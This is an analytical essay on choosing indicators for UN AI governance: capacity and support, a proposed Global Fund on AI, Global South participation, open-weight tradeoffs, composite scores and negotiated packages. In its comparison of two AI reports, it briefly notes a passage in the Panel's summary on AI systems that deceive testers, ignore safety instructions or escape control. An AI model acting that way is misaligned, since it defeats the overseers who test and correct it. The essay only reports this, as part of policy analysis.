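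IDDRI, a French think tank, said the deal still prevented a complete failure. Governments now have an official measure of support from developed countries, which many developing countries had wanted from the start. But the negotiators chose the indicators before agreeing how to calculate most of them, and they made the list hard to use for comparisons. An AI assessment that copied their approach might adopt indicators quickly but then spend years working out what they mean.

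### Paired indicators for AI

An assessment could publish indicators in pairs, one for a country's capacity and one for the foreign support it received, so that it doesn't have to choose between blaming the country for weak capacity and blaming donors for not providing what they owe. Most existing capacity indexes measure only the country. For skills, the assessment could report the share of officials who have passed a course on evaluating AI systems, alongside the number whose training foreign governments or companies paid for.

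Neither the share of officials who are trained nor the record of foreign support is enough alone. Suppose 10,000 officials in a country need the training and 2,000 have had it, 500 of them at foreign expense. If donors then stop paying and the government trains the next 500 itself, the share of trained officials rises from 20% to 25%, and only the record of foreign support shows that the donors have left. If donors instead train 3,000 more officials and all of them take jobs abroad, the record of support looks excellent, but the government still has 2,000 trained officials.

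Even the pair doesn't show whether the support was adequate. To judge that, assessors would need an estimate of what the country needed. The Belém indicators on technology and capacity-building do cover both the support developing countries need and the support they receive. But a government that hopes for aid has a reason to exaggerate its needs, and a donor has a reason to call them exaggerated. An independent estimate would help, as would publishing the assumptions behind it.

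Compute is harder to count than training. An assessment could pair the number of AI chips in a country with the discounted computing time that outsiders offer it. Suppose a foreign cloud company offers a university the use of 1,000 chips for a year at 60% off its usual price of $2 per chip-hour. The offer covers 8.76 million chip-hours, but its value depends on what the assessors count.

| What the assessors count | Value |
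|---|---|
| Full price of the computing time on offer | $17.5 million |
| Discount on all of it | $10.5 million |
| Discount on the 30% that the university uses | $3.2 million |
| Saving on that 30%, compared with a rival that charges $1.20 | $1.1 million |

The company would presumably prefer to report $17.5 million. The last figure is closest to what the university gained, but calculating it requires data on use and on rivals' prices. An assessment should at least record the computing time used instead of the time offered, just as climate campaigners want to distinguish money paid out from money pledged. It should also show how long the discount lasts, because a university that builds its research around cheap chips could be in trouble when the price goes back up.

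The terms of the support matter too. If an assessment counts only face value, a $10 million loan to buy a foreign AI system counts the same as a $10 million grant, though the country has to repay the loan. Climate Action Network found that the experts' list had no indicator of the quality of finance, such as whether the finance was predictable or added to debt.

### The proposed Global Fund on AI

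A common fund would be the most obvious thing for such indicators to track. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" to build AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). The ideas in his 2025 report included bonds that would raise money immediately against donors' future pledges, and co-financing with development banks. Creditors could also forgive a country's debt if it committed to spending on AI capacity.

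In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, a sum he described as less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. The money would go towards skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. Shared equally among the G77's 134 members, it would come to about $22 million each.

At that point the fund was still a proposal, so an indicator of money paid through it would have been zero. Governments had made other offers, such as Brazil's two universities, China's scientific goods, and American loans and volunteers. These would be awkward to convert into a single unit, so an assessment could list the amount delivered of each type.

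One option in the 2025 report, performance-based grants, would repeat the fight over adaptation. The fund would pay out only when countries achieved outcomes set in advance, Digital Watch reported. The argument for these grants is that they would improve accountability and make measurable progress more likely. But they would also turn indicators of a country's capacity into conditions for aid, which developing countries ruled out in Belém. Suppose a grant depends on raising the share of trained officials from 20% to 40%. A ministry with too few trainers might reach only 25% and lose the money it needed to hire more. The fund could reduce this risk by paying for training in advance and using the results to decide what help to offer next.

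### Double counting, private money and liability

Donor governments would probably object, among other things, that an AI indicator of support could count the same money twice. If Japan gave a fund $50 million and the fund spent $40 million of it in Ghana, adding the two records would show $90 million of support when only $50 million was given. Assessors can avoid this by counting money only when it reaches the country that uses it, and keeping donors' reports as a check. They would still need a rule for projects with several purposes, such as a data centre that a donor has already reported as climate aid because it runs on solar power.

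Donors may also object that a count of public money leaves out most of what the private sector does. The objection is stronger for AI than for climate adaptation because private companies build and own most of the technology. A company that offers a free model in Swahili might do more for Tanzania than a small government grant. But if assessors put everything into one total, a $1 billion commercial data centre that serves foreign customers would far outweigh spending on training. It would be fairer to report public grants, public loans, company donations and commercial investment separately. Readers could then see whether a rise came from aid or from a company expecting a profit.

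The objection about liability is more political. A donor might worry that a yearly table of what it gave would become evidence of what it owed. Supporters can reply that measuring a payment doesn't create a duty to make it, and that governments can attach a disclaimer, as they did in Belém. But as Panama's protest shows, countries that believe a debt exists may see the disclaimer as a way of denying it.

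Climate donors have less reason for this worry than AI donors would. The Paris Agreement already obliges developed countries to provide finance, and they have emitted much of the carbon dioxide that makes adaptation necessary. Governments have asked only for voluntary financing of AI capacity, and they have not agreed on an equivalent of past emissions for working out who owes what. Some campaigners would argue that richer countries owe something for cheap data work and minerals from the Global South, but counting training places or chip-hours would not settle that claim.

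An AI indicator that copied the climate wording about support from "developed countries" would leave out China's training programmes and computing centres abroad, because China counts as a developing country in the climate talks. Germanwatch, a German environmental organisation, noted that some governments have pushed to widen the group of contributors to climate finance. An AI assessment could avoid the label by recording support from every government and company that provides it. China would then get credit for its support, though it might object if the assessment implied that it had a duty to provide more.

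## Does Global South participation change what is tracked?

In Belém, developing countries negotiated the adaptation indicators themselves and obtained an official measure of what richer countries give. Members of the UN's AI panel, however, write their assessment without asking governments to approve it, so it is less clear that involving more people from the Global South would change what the assessment measures.

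"Participation" can mean being represented, helping choose which questions people ask, or having the data to answer them. A country can have one of these without the others. For example, a minister from Malawi could attend the Dialogue in Geneva after others had settled the agenda months earlier, and have no survey data on AI use at home. PNAI (2026), a policy network on AI within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, similarly wanted people from developing countries to be "not only represented" at the Dialogue but able to shape its priorities.

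### Seats

The best-known figure on countries' absence from AI governance comes from the UN advisory body, which counted 118 countries in 2024 that belonged to none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, according to the United Nations, and the remaining 68 belonged to some. The figure therefore measures absence from smaller forums.

In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI repeated the number more loosely, crediting the UN trade and development agency for the finding that 118 countries were "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That was out of date within a week, when the Dialogue in Geneva drew delegations from 163 countries. Only about 30 UN members stayed away, so even if all of them were among the 118, about 88 of the 118 took part.

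Reported attendance at the meeting varies. CADE gives the Co-Chairs' figure of more than 3,000. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The day after the meeting, Co-Chair Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador, spoke of over 100 countries and 2,200 participants. Some of these figures may count people who registered and others people who attended.

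The table sorts the Panel's 40 members by nationality into the UN's regional groups, with the United States and Türkiye in the Western group.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 38% | 15% |

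If seats followed the number of states, the Western group would have 6 members and Africa 11. But the Panel is still far more mixed than the companies that build frontier AI. Seventeen of its members are nationals of G77 countries, or 19 counting the two from China. Only four, from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda, come from countries the UN classes as least developed. Nationality is also only a rough guide to experience, since a Nigerian who spent their whole career at a Canadian university would count as African.

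### A say in the questions

From January 2026 the Dialogue's organisers held consultations online, by region and by theme, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This doesn't show that the South wants access and the North wants safety, because respondents were grouped by type rather than region. The governments of Germany and Ghana fall in the same category, and a campaign group in Nairobi may have been among those that chose safety. "Safety" could mean protecting children from chatbots, which has little to do with frontier risk.

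The G77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in their *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva. The statement named four areas for future work: capacity-building, financing, turning discussion into practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN. The group said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to "knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships". It did not propose indicators, but this is a fairly direct statement of what it would want to count, and all five items concern access or support.

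The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) raises concern about dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on a country's own national data. An indicator of this dependence would have to show how much of a country's data foreign developers had used and what the country got in return. Few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to calculate it.

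The clearest sign that governments influenced the Panel's questions is the Panel's November brief on AI capacity-building, the subject governments had ranked first. It was published about four months after they met. Capacity-building was not among the possible brief topics the Panel had listed in July, but the Panel had promised to take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account. This doesn't prove that governments' views led to the brief, because the list was open-ended and the Panel had already called capacity "undermeasured" before the meeting.

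The Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting also gave capacity a prominent place, and two of the four areas of agreement in the UN ODET entry deal with it. Protecting children stood out among the recurring themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The four areas of agreement do not mention "red lines" (uses of AI that governments would ban outright) or the environmental impact of AI, although civil society groups had asked for both in July. Since the Co-Chairs were looking for agreement, a missing topic may be one on which states disagreed. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that the Co-Chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

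Civil society groups were also unhappy with the process. Five coalitions, including the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They complained that they had few chances to talk to governments directly and that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice. They also wanted help with visas and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

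The day after the Dialogue, others raised similar complaints at a meeting that the Global Network Initiative organised with a Delhi research centre. According to the Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, people there described some of the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue". The Co-Chairs attended and partly agreed. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, acknowledged that Indigenous Peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers.

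Governments from the South had a better experience. In April the G77 and China asked for travel support so that developing countries could attend, and in May they praised the preparatory sessions as "structured in a highly appropriate manner". That was a reasonable view for diplomats who were able to speak at the sessions. An Indigenous group from one of their countries might have had no way to take part, so counting national delegations would miss much of what the campaigners complained about.

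### Who supplies the numbers

Even with a fair share of seats and a say in the agenda, Panel members from the Global South could report only what someone had already measured. The Panel found that evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings. For example, its overview compares a US study, in which young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect. The overview has no such figure for a developing country.

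The sources of the overview's numbers vary by subject. Three headline test scores for frontier models come from two American organisations, Scale AI and Epoch AI. The figures on concentration come from the OECD, Stanford University and the dataset of AI clusters by Pilz and colleagues. UN agencies supplied most of the figures on access and capacity, such as the share of teachers who use AI and the share of developing countries with a national AI strategy. If the agencies' budgets shrank, the access figures would probably deteriorate first, while American researchers would keep testing frontier models.

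Campaigners in the Global South rely on some of the same sources. To show that American companies dominate the market, Third World Network quoted an analysis by RAND, an American think tank. The analysis found that American language models received about 93% of visits to the main AI chat sites in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%.

Data collected in the Global South can reach the Panel's report, which includes an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries there have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The five coalitions asked for money for more local research like this and for comparable benchmarks that don't come from AI vendors, arguing that the datasets researchers treat as the "gold standard" largely leave out the Global South. This would cost far more than travel support. Basic statistics alone would cost about $20 million a year per country, according to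 the estimate for the SDG indicators.

### The two reports compared

If participation changes what an assessment tracks, the Panel's report should contain different measures from the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, which fewer countries back. One way to check is to count the measures in the parts that busy readers are most likely to see. These are the list of key developments, executive summary and introduction in the safety report, and the executive summary and opening chapter in the Panel's report.

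The count includes every number, exact or rough, that describes AI, its use, its effects or the rules for it. A measure that appears twice counts once. Numbers about the reports themselves, other technologies or the more distant past do not count. Each measure goes into a category according to what it counts, whatever argument it supports:

- Frontier risk covers what the most capable systems can do, attacks and safeguards.
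- Access and capacity covers who uses AI and what countries need in order to use it well.
- Concentration covers the shares that a few countries or firms hold.
- Everything else, including benefits, is "other".

| | International AI Safety Report | Panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk | 3: length of tasks that agents complete; share of software flaws an agent found in a competition; companies with frontier safety frameworks | 1: how fast agents' task length doubles |
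| Access and capacity | 3: weekly users; share of the population using AI; users of AI companion apps | 3: weekly users; researchers using AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins; time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users |
| Concentration | 0 | 1: countries' shares of computing power |
| Other | 1: investment in data centres | 5: proteins AlphaFold has covered; faster materials discovery; time saved in screening research papers; number of governance instruments; share of chatbot conversations about health |
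| Total | 7 | 10 |

Frontier risk accounts for 43% of the safety report's measures and 10% of the Panel's, and only the Panel measures concentration. The Panel's more global membership could explain both differences. But each report has three measures of access and capacity, and the Panel's extra measures are mostly about benefits to science.

The safety report, though focused on frontier risk, also has the more useful figure on the access gap. Bengio and colleagues wrote that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In the corresponding parts of its report, the Panel wrote that adoption in the Global South lags "far behind" but gave no number.

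The result depends on which chapters are counted. Under the same rules, the Panel's next chapter, an overview of the evidence, adds 24 measures: 7 on frontier risk, 5 on access and capacity, 4 on concentration and 8 others. With that chapter included, frontier risk and access each make up 24% of the Panel's 34 measures, and concentration makes up 15%. Another reader could easily classify two or three of the measures differently. For instance, the effect of training on a model's persuasiveness is counted here as frontier risk but could just as well go under "other".

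The comparison can't show that Southern members caused any of these differences. The two reports have different remits, so the numbers would probably have differed even if the same 40 people had written both. The reports also share people and evidence. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the Panel. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, are senior advisers to the safety report, which the Panel cites repeatedly.

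The safety report also had Southern participants. Of the 29 countries it lists as having nominated advisers, 11 (38%) belong to the G77, not counting China. That is not far below the 43% of the Panel's members who come from G77 countries. But the advisers gave technical feedback while the writing team decided what to include, whereas the Panel's members control their own text.

Counting numbers also misses what the Panel discussed only in words. Its summary has a long passage on systems that deceive testers, ignore safety instructions or escape control, but the passage contains no numbers. The count therefore understates the Panel's concern with frontier risk, which has only a fifth as many numbers as "other" subjects. A fairer test would follow one group over time. If the Panel's first full report in 2027 has new measures of capacity, and the consultations or the November brief asked for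 them, the case for Global South influence will be much stronger.

### Differences within the Global South

Some developing countries are building their own AI. The Panel lists Falcon, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, and projects in India alongside France's Mistral. Brazil is not on that list, but it was the only South American country where the census of large cloud companies found AI chips. India's technology minister has asked for fair access to compute. These governments have not said which indicators they prefer, but counts of local models or of chips located in each country would show them making progress.

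The same counts would be of little use to the least developed countries, most of which would score zero every year. Suppose the Global South has 600,000 AI chips, and three developing countries add a total of 400,000 while the 40 poorest add none. The Global South's total rises by 67% to 1 million, but the typical least developed country still has none. A headline about the South catching up would be accurate but of no use to Burundi, whose government would learn more from the price of an hour of rented computing time or from how well a model handles Kirundi.

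China complicates any total for the South even more. The G77 lists China as a member, but China sees itself as a partner of the group, which is why the group signs its statements "the Group of 77 and China". In Geneva, China was covered by the group's statement and also made its own on AI divides, which its mission published as *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). China can therefore support developing countries' demands for access while being one of the two main suppliers.

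By the Panel's figures, China has 15% of the computing power in known AI clusters, and all countries other than China and the United States together have 10%. The Global South's share is therefore between 15% and 25% if China is included, and less than 10% if it isn't, because the 10% also includes Europe and Japan. In 2024 the UN advisory body wrote that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. The body must have excluded China from that category, although China counts as a developing country in the climate talks.

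Negotiating as a bloc can also hide what members want. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the G77's Geneva statement. Uruguay read out that statement but referred to human rights law in its own. An assessor who relied on the group's text could conclude that Uruguay had no interest in measuring whether AI violates people's rights.

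Some Southern governments also take part in AI talks outside the UN. This summer, France brought India, Kenya, Brazil and Egypt into talks among advanced economies on incident sharing, supply chains and AI infrastructure, according to Tanner and colleagues. Those four can influence how rich countries define an AI incident, but most of the G77 can't and may depend more on the UN for a say.

### Does participation crowd out frontier risk?

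People who put frontier risk first might worry that a more inclusive process will give it lower priority, and they have some evidence. Governments ranked capacity-building above safety in the consultations, none of the G77's four areas for future work is about safety, and the Co-Chairs did not list the dangers of frontier AI as a separate area of agreement. The Panel can also write only a limited number of briefs a year, so a brief on capacity takes time that its members could have spent on loss of control.

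But the same governments and groups also ask for safety. In its statement, the G77 called human oversight, accountability and safeguards against bias essential, provided that countries get support to put them into practice. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia nominated advisers to the safety report. This doesn't commit them to the report's conclusions, but they would be unlikely to nominate advisers if they thought frontier risk was a distraction.

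Civil society groups from the South went further. In April the Global South Alliance told the Dialogue's organisers that agreeing on definitions of red lines would be a critical outcome. The Global Digital Justice Forum instead began its submission with the principle that rich countries have larger responsibilities. By the end of July both networks had signed the five coalitions' joint text, which called for bans or moratoria on mass biometric surveillance, on social scoring, and on AI that meaningfully increases the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last of these is also a central concern of the safety report.

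At the meeting organised with the Delhi centre, participants proposed that developers should have a duty to build systems people can control, and that states should sign a framework of red lines within a year. Some thought the Panel's report led with opportunities and included too little about risks in particular places. They also objected that Western countries dominate the institutes that test AI for safety. The organisers reported strong participation from the global majority, a term that largely overlaps with the Global South. They did not name speakers, so readers cannot tell who made which point.

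Southern participants seem mostly to add subjects to the list rather than remove frontier risk from it, though governments give safety a lower priority than the campaigners do. Southern participants also tend to want different safety measures. A British official and the five coalitions would both welcome a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, but the coalitions would also want to know whether a diagnostic tool works equally well for women and men. The Panel suggests that misuse safeguards may also need to cover scams on East African mobile money platforms in local languages. Developers' usual tests of dangerous capabilities would miss both the diagnostic tool's unequal performance and the scams.

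If weakly defended countries do suffer more from AI misuse, Southern governments would have the most reason to demand frontier measures. The Panel asserts that the Global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks", but it cites only a multilingual dataset of stereotypes, which is weak support for a claim about fraud or cyberattacks. To test the claim, researchers would need comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, losses and recovery times from countries such as Bangladesh and Senegal as well as the United States.

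## Can one set hold risk, access and concentration measures?

Some people think that measures of risk, access and concentration complement one another. Comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, for example, would show people who worry about frontier risk where the harm falls, and show people who want to build capacity which countries recover slowly. Others think the three compete for attention, money and data, because readers will remember only a few numbers, each number costs money to produce, and companies and statistical offices will answer only so many questions.

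### Complements and rivals

Guterres has treated the aims as complementary. In a speech published by the United Nations, he called policy, science and capacity the three pillars of AI cooperation and included safety standards in the AI divide, alongside computing power and training. The South Centre likewise wants developing countries to have institutions that can test, evaluate and verify AI systems. A count of countries with such an institution would fit under either safety or capacity.

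The OECD (2026) made its written submission to the first Dialogue on the organisers' form, which listed seven themes and let respondents choose at most four as priorities. Safe AI, capacity-building and open AI models were separate themes, so a respondent could pick all three.

A limited budget would make the choice of measures harder. Suppose the Panel had $2 million for new data. It could fund 20 household surveys at $100,000 each or four rounds of frontier model tests at $500,000 each, but not both. Existing data would help, and the OECD has offered the Dialogue its incident monitor and its dashboards for tracking progress. But the more an assessment relies on these sources, the more its coverage will depend on what the OECD already measures.

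More money could largely end that kind of rivalry, but it would not help when the same event improves one indicator and worsens another, as when a company publishes a powerful model.

### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI compared four degrees of openness, shown here in shortened form.

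| | Proprietary | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is open | Nothing substantial | Final weights | Weights and some of what others need to reproduce them, such as training data | The entire process |
| Outsiders' control | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum, but currently insufficient | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

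Outsiders gain control gradually as openness increases, but the developer loses nearly all its ability to limit misuse as soon as it publishes the weights. If an assessment scored openness from 0 to 3, the step from 0 to 1, where the weights are published, would matter far more for safety than the two later steps.

Suppose ten models lead the field, eight of them closed, and a company publishes the weights of one of the eight. The number of universities and ministries in developing countries that run their own copy of a leading model rises from 40 to 90, so access improves. The share of leading models whose developers can monitor use and cut off abusers falls from 80% to 70%, so safeguards get worse. One measure of concentration, the share of the world's compute held by the five largest owners of AI chips, stays at 71%.

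A different measure of concentration, the largest supplier's share of ministries' AI use, would improve. It might fall from 60% to 45% if ministries switched to their own copies of the model. But many would have to rent chips to run it, possibly from the same large cloud companies. In that case, they would depend less on one company's model but just as much on its data centres.

The Panel found that developers in the Global South have adapted open-weight models to predict crop yields and to read medical images at the point of care, but also that people can tune even small open models to be as persuasive as frontier ones. The gains in access fade as a model ages, whereas nobody can recall its weights if it turns out to be dangerous. A yearly score would treat a lost point of safety and a gained point of access as equally reversible.

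Publishing weights also has a safety benefit, because outsiders can audit the model without asking its developer. If more developers published weights, an indicator of how many leading models outsiders can inspect would improve while the indicator of safeguards got worse, even though both measure safety. Their relative importance probably depends on how capable the models are. Losing control of a weak model does little harm, but the Panel warned that open models may reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure. An assessment could show both the risk and the benefit by reporting what the best open model can do alongside the number of people who use open models.

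The South Centre wants the UN to promote open-source AI so that countries can adapt it and avoid being locked into a single company's technology. It would presumably record the release of a new open-source model as progress. A government tester who had found that the model helps novices make pathogens would record the same release as a setback. The two could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the year had been good overall.

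### An invented score

To combine such numbers into one score, someone must decide how much extra access makes up for a given loss of safety. They do this by giving each subject a weight, meaning its share of the total (unrelated to a model's weights). In the invented example below, scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. When one subject gets half the weight, the other two get a quarter each.

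| | First review | Second review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Access | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Dispersal of compute | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| **Total, equal weights** | 38.3 | 38.3 | 0 |
| **Total, half on safety** | 43.75 | 38.75 | −5 |
| **Total, half on access** | 36.25 | 40 | +3.75 |
| **Total, half on dispersal** | 35 | 36.25 | +1.25 |

With equal weights, nothing seems to have happened, although safety has fallen by a third. If s is the weight on safety and access and dispersal share the rest equally, the total changes by:

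change = −20s + 15(1 − s)/2 + 5(1 − s)/2 = 10 − 30s

The total doesn't change when s is exactly one third. It falls by 2 points when s is 40% and rises by 1 when s is 30%. A delegation that negotiated s down by a few percentage points could therefore turn the year's decline into progress.

Governments would fight over the weights because they could do this calculation before agreeing to them. A country that had just doubled its number of AI users would want a heavy weight on access, while one that feared engineered pandemics would want it on safety. No experiment could show which was right, since weights express how much of one thing people would give up for another. Weights also affect behaviour, because with half the weight on access and a quarter on safety, a government could make up for a 20-point loss in safety with a 10-point gain in access.

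Even if the assessors agreed on weights, they could still disagree about how to score and combine the measures. If they gave full marks for 50% of adults using AI instead of 100%, the access scores might double to 60 and 90, and the equally weighted total would rise by 5 points between the two reviews. They could also multiply the three original scores and take the cube root, which gives less credit for uneven results. That total would rise from 35.6 to 37.8 because the scores are closer together at the second review.

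Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, give government policy 60% of the weight, the conditions that support responsible AI 30%, and civil society's engagement 10%. They chose these weights because they see government action as the main driver of responsible AI. They hope to raise civil society's share once the data improve, so for now a subject that is hard to measure counts for less.

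Norway stays first when the ranking of 135 countries is recalculated with other weights and methods. South Africa ranks 77th but could be as high as 48th. China ranks 42nd, but its position ranges from 40th to 72nd across the reported alternatives, so its diplomats have good reason to examine the method.

Equal weights are not neutral either, because the result still depends on which measures the assessors include. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) averages six groups of measures equally, and one group is defence, based on military spending and military power. France scores 8.15 out of 10, but would score 7.93 without defence.

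### Four designs

Several organisations have asked for a way to track progress. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, records a call for a UN-wide reporting framework on AI governance by 2026, similar to those for climate. Neither this call nor the South Centre's request for measurable progress specifies how to arrange the measures. Negotiators would have at least four options, and the table gives a guess at what each of the four camps would gain from them.

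| | Frontier risk first | Access first | Concentration first | No common set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One composite score | A headline that falls with safety, given enough weight | A headline that rises with access, given enough weight | Some influence on the headline | An easy target for criticism |
| Separate groups, no total | Losses of safety stay visible | A group of its own | A group of its own, if others agree | No official ranking |
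| Small core, optional additions | Perhaps a common count of incidents | Probably most of the core | Probably only optional measures | Freedom to ignore most of the list |
| Provisional indicators with a review date | Room for tests that are still immature | Time to find money for surveys | Room for private estimates | A chance to end them |

A composite score is easy to remember and to put in a headline. Its main fault is that gains in one subject can hide losses in another. Adeleke and colleagues partly address this with a penalty for governments that use AI systems posing unacceptable risks. The penalty multiplies a country's final score by 0.96 for one such system and by 0.9 for four or more. A country with 70 points and four systems would end up with 63. A fifth system would not lower the score further, so the penalty does least to deter the governments that already use the most.

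The OECD.AI Index shows that an intergovernmental body can publish a composite index. But OECD (2026) uses it partly to track how countries carry out a recommendation on AI that OECD members had already adopted, and UN members have no comparable text that ranks safety, access and dispersal of compute. A composite would also have to cover much more than capability, and even two companies in the same city could not agree on one measure of that, as the dispute over perplexity showed.

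Reporting groups of indicators separately avoids the need to weight them against each other. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, uses this design to assess how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It has 22 indicators in six groups and no overall score. It lists countries by income level and then alphabetically, and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. The results can still show where the gaps are, since countries earned one of the top two grades in 51% of the assessments of institutions but only 36% of those of verification and compliance.

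However, a journalist could easily turn those grades into a league table by counting each country's top marks. Groups with four indicators would then count for more than groups with three, which would reintroduce weights that nobody chose.

Negotiators would also argue about how to group the indicators and what goes in each group. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first Dialogue had four clusters: opportunities, divides in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. If negotiators grouped the indicators the same way, concentration would have no group. A single figure can also fit in several groups. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) puts the total compute used to train a country's models under "Safety", but it could also be used to measure capacity or concentration.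 A country that trained larger models might look stronger in one group and more worrying in another.

Under a small-core design, every government would accept perhaps six measures and could add others. The South Centre has asked for interoperable rather than uniform regulation, and this design would apply a similar idea to measurement. But a core that every government accepts might include only what the Center on International Cooperation calls the lowest common denominator, perhaps internet access and national AI strategies.

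The option to decline would damage model tests most, because the United States and China could leave that part of the list empty if both declined. Negotiators could reduce this problem by choosing core measures that outsiders can estimate without a government's consent, such as chip shipments from trade records or the local price of an AI assistant.

Provisional indicators suit a field in which tests become too easy as models improve. The Panel reported that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. An assessment that had adopted it in 2023 for ten years would now have a measure that can barely separate strong models from stronger ones. A review every two years would let assessors replace it, but they would need to run the old and new tests side by side for a year. If the leading model scored 95% on the old test and 50% on the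 new one, readers would know that the drop came from the change of test.

The outcome of the review depends on whether indicators expire or continue by default. If governments decide by consensus, a single government's objection can end an indicator that expires unless renewed, or keep a useless one that continues unless removed. The United States would probably prefer expiry, while supporters of an unpopular measure, such as one of chip ownership, would want it to continue by default.

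### Package deals

Whatever the design of the set, the most likely way to include measures of risk, access and concentration is a package deal, in which each side accepts measures it dislikes in return for the ones it wants. Suppose each of three blocs values its own measure at 3 points and each of the other two at −1. In separate votes, every measure would lose by two blocs to one. The package is worth 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point to each bloc, so all three would accept it.

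The same arithmetic explains why such lists grow. Suppose each bloc adds another measure that it values at 1 point and the others dislike by 1 point. The three additions are worth 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 to each bloc, which cancels its gain from the original deal. But no bloc will withdraw its addition alone, because it would lose a point and the other two additions would remain. Something similar may happen to any list that many parties write, perhaps including the SDG framework, which has 234 indicators.

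A package also fails if one side strongly dislikes a single part of it. If the United States valued a yearly figure on concentration at −3 instead of −1, the original package would be worth −1 to it. It could refuse the package or demand wording that made the figure harmless, much as governments in Belém attached disclaimers to their adaptation indicators.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) come closest to proposing a package for the Dialogue. They recommend a single roadmap with three pillars (risks, rewards and rules) and six annexes that governments could negotiate. Supporters of frontier-risk measures would get a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. Developing countries would get a framework for sharing compute, data and skills, possibly with a voluntary fund. Camelli and de Mooij argue that countries made progress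 on climate change, migration and health only when they brought scattered efforts into one agreement with annexes.

The roadmap is a plan for institutions and rules and does not include a set of indicators. Camelli and de Mooij discuss concentration as a problem but give it no pillar, so those who want it measured would have to settle for shared access to compute. Shared access would help a university that needs computing time, but it would not show who owns the chips. The paper also gives the access annex two names, "AI Capacity and Access Framework" and "AI Infrastructure Access Framework". The difference hardly matters in a policy paper, but a negotiator choosing indicators would have to know whether to count skills or data centres.

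It is also unclear who would make the deal. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, and the Panel's members are supposed to follow evidence rather than trade one measure for another. The consultations before the 2027 meeting are the most obvious chance to agree on which subjects to cover, leaving the Panel to choose the measures.

The other drawback of a package is vague wording, because each side has to be able to read its own aims into the text. In the summary of the first Dialogue published by UN ODET, one sentence covers AI's promise for development, six kinds of implications, the weighing of opportunities against risks, and the need for capacity. Few governments could object to that sentence, but it is too vague for anyone to measure.

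A single indicator can also combine too many things. One of the World Internet Conference's 22 indicators covers "Organizational governance architecture, resource investment, willingness to govern, and implementation capacity". A country with plenty of money and no willingness to govern could get the same grade as a poor country that is trying hard, and readers could not tell the two apart from the grade.

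Negotiators could limit both problems by allowing each bloc the same small number of measures, say four, and accepting a measure only if it has a unit, a data source and a funder. The limit would probably lead blocs to drop their weaker ideas, and requiring a unit would prevent them from submitting statements that can't be quantified. But requiring a funder would favour rich governments unless a common fund paid for at least some of the measures that poorer countries choose.
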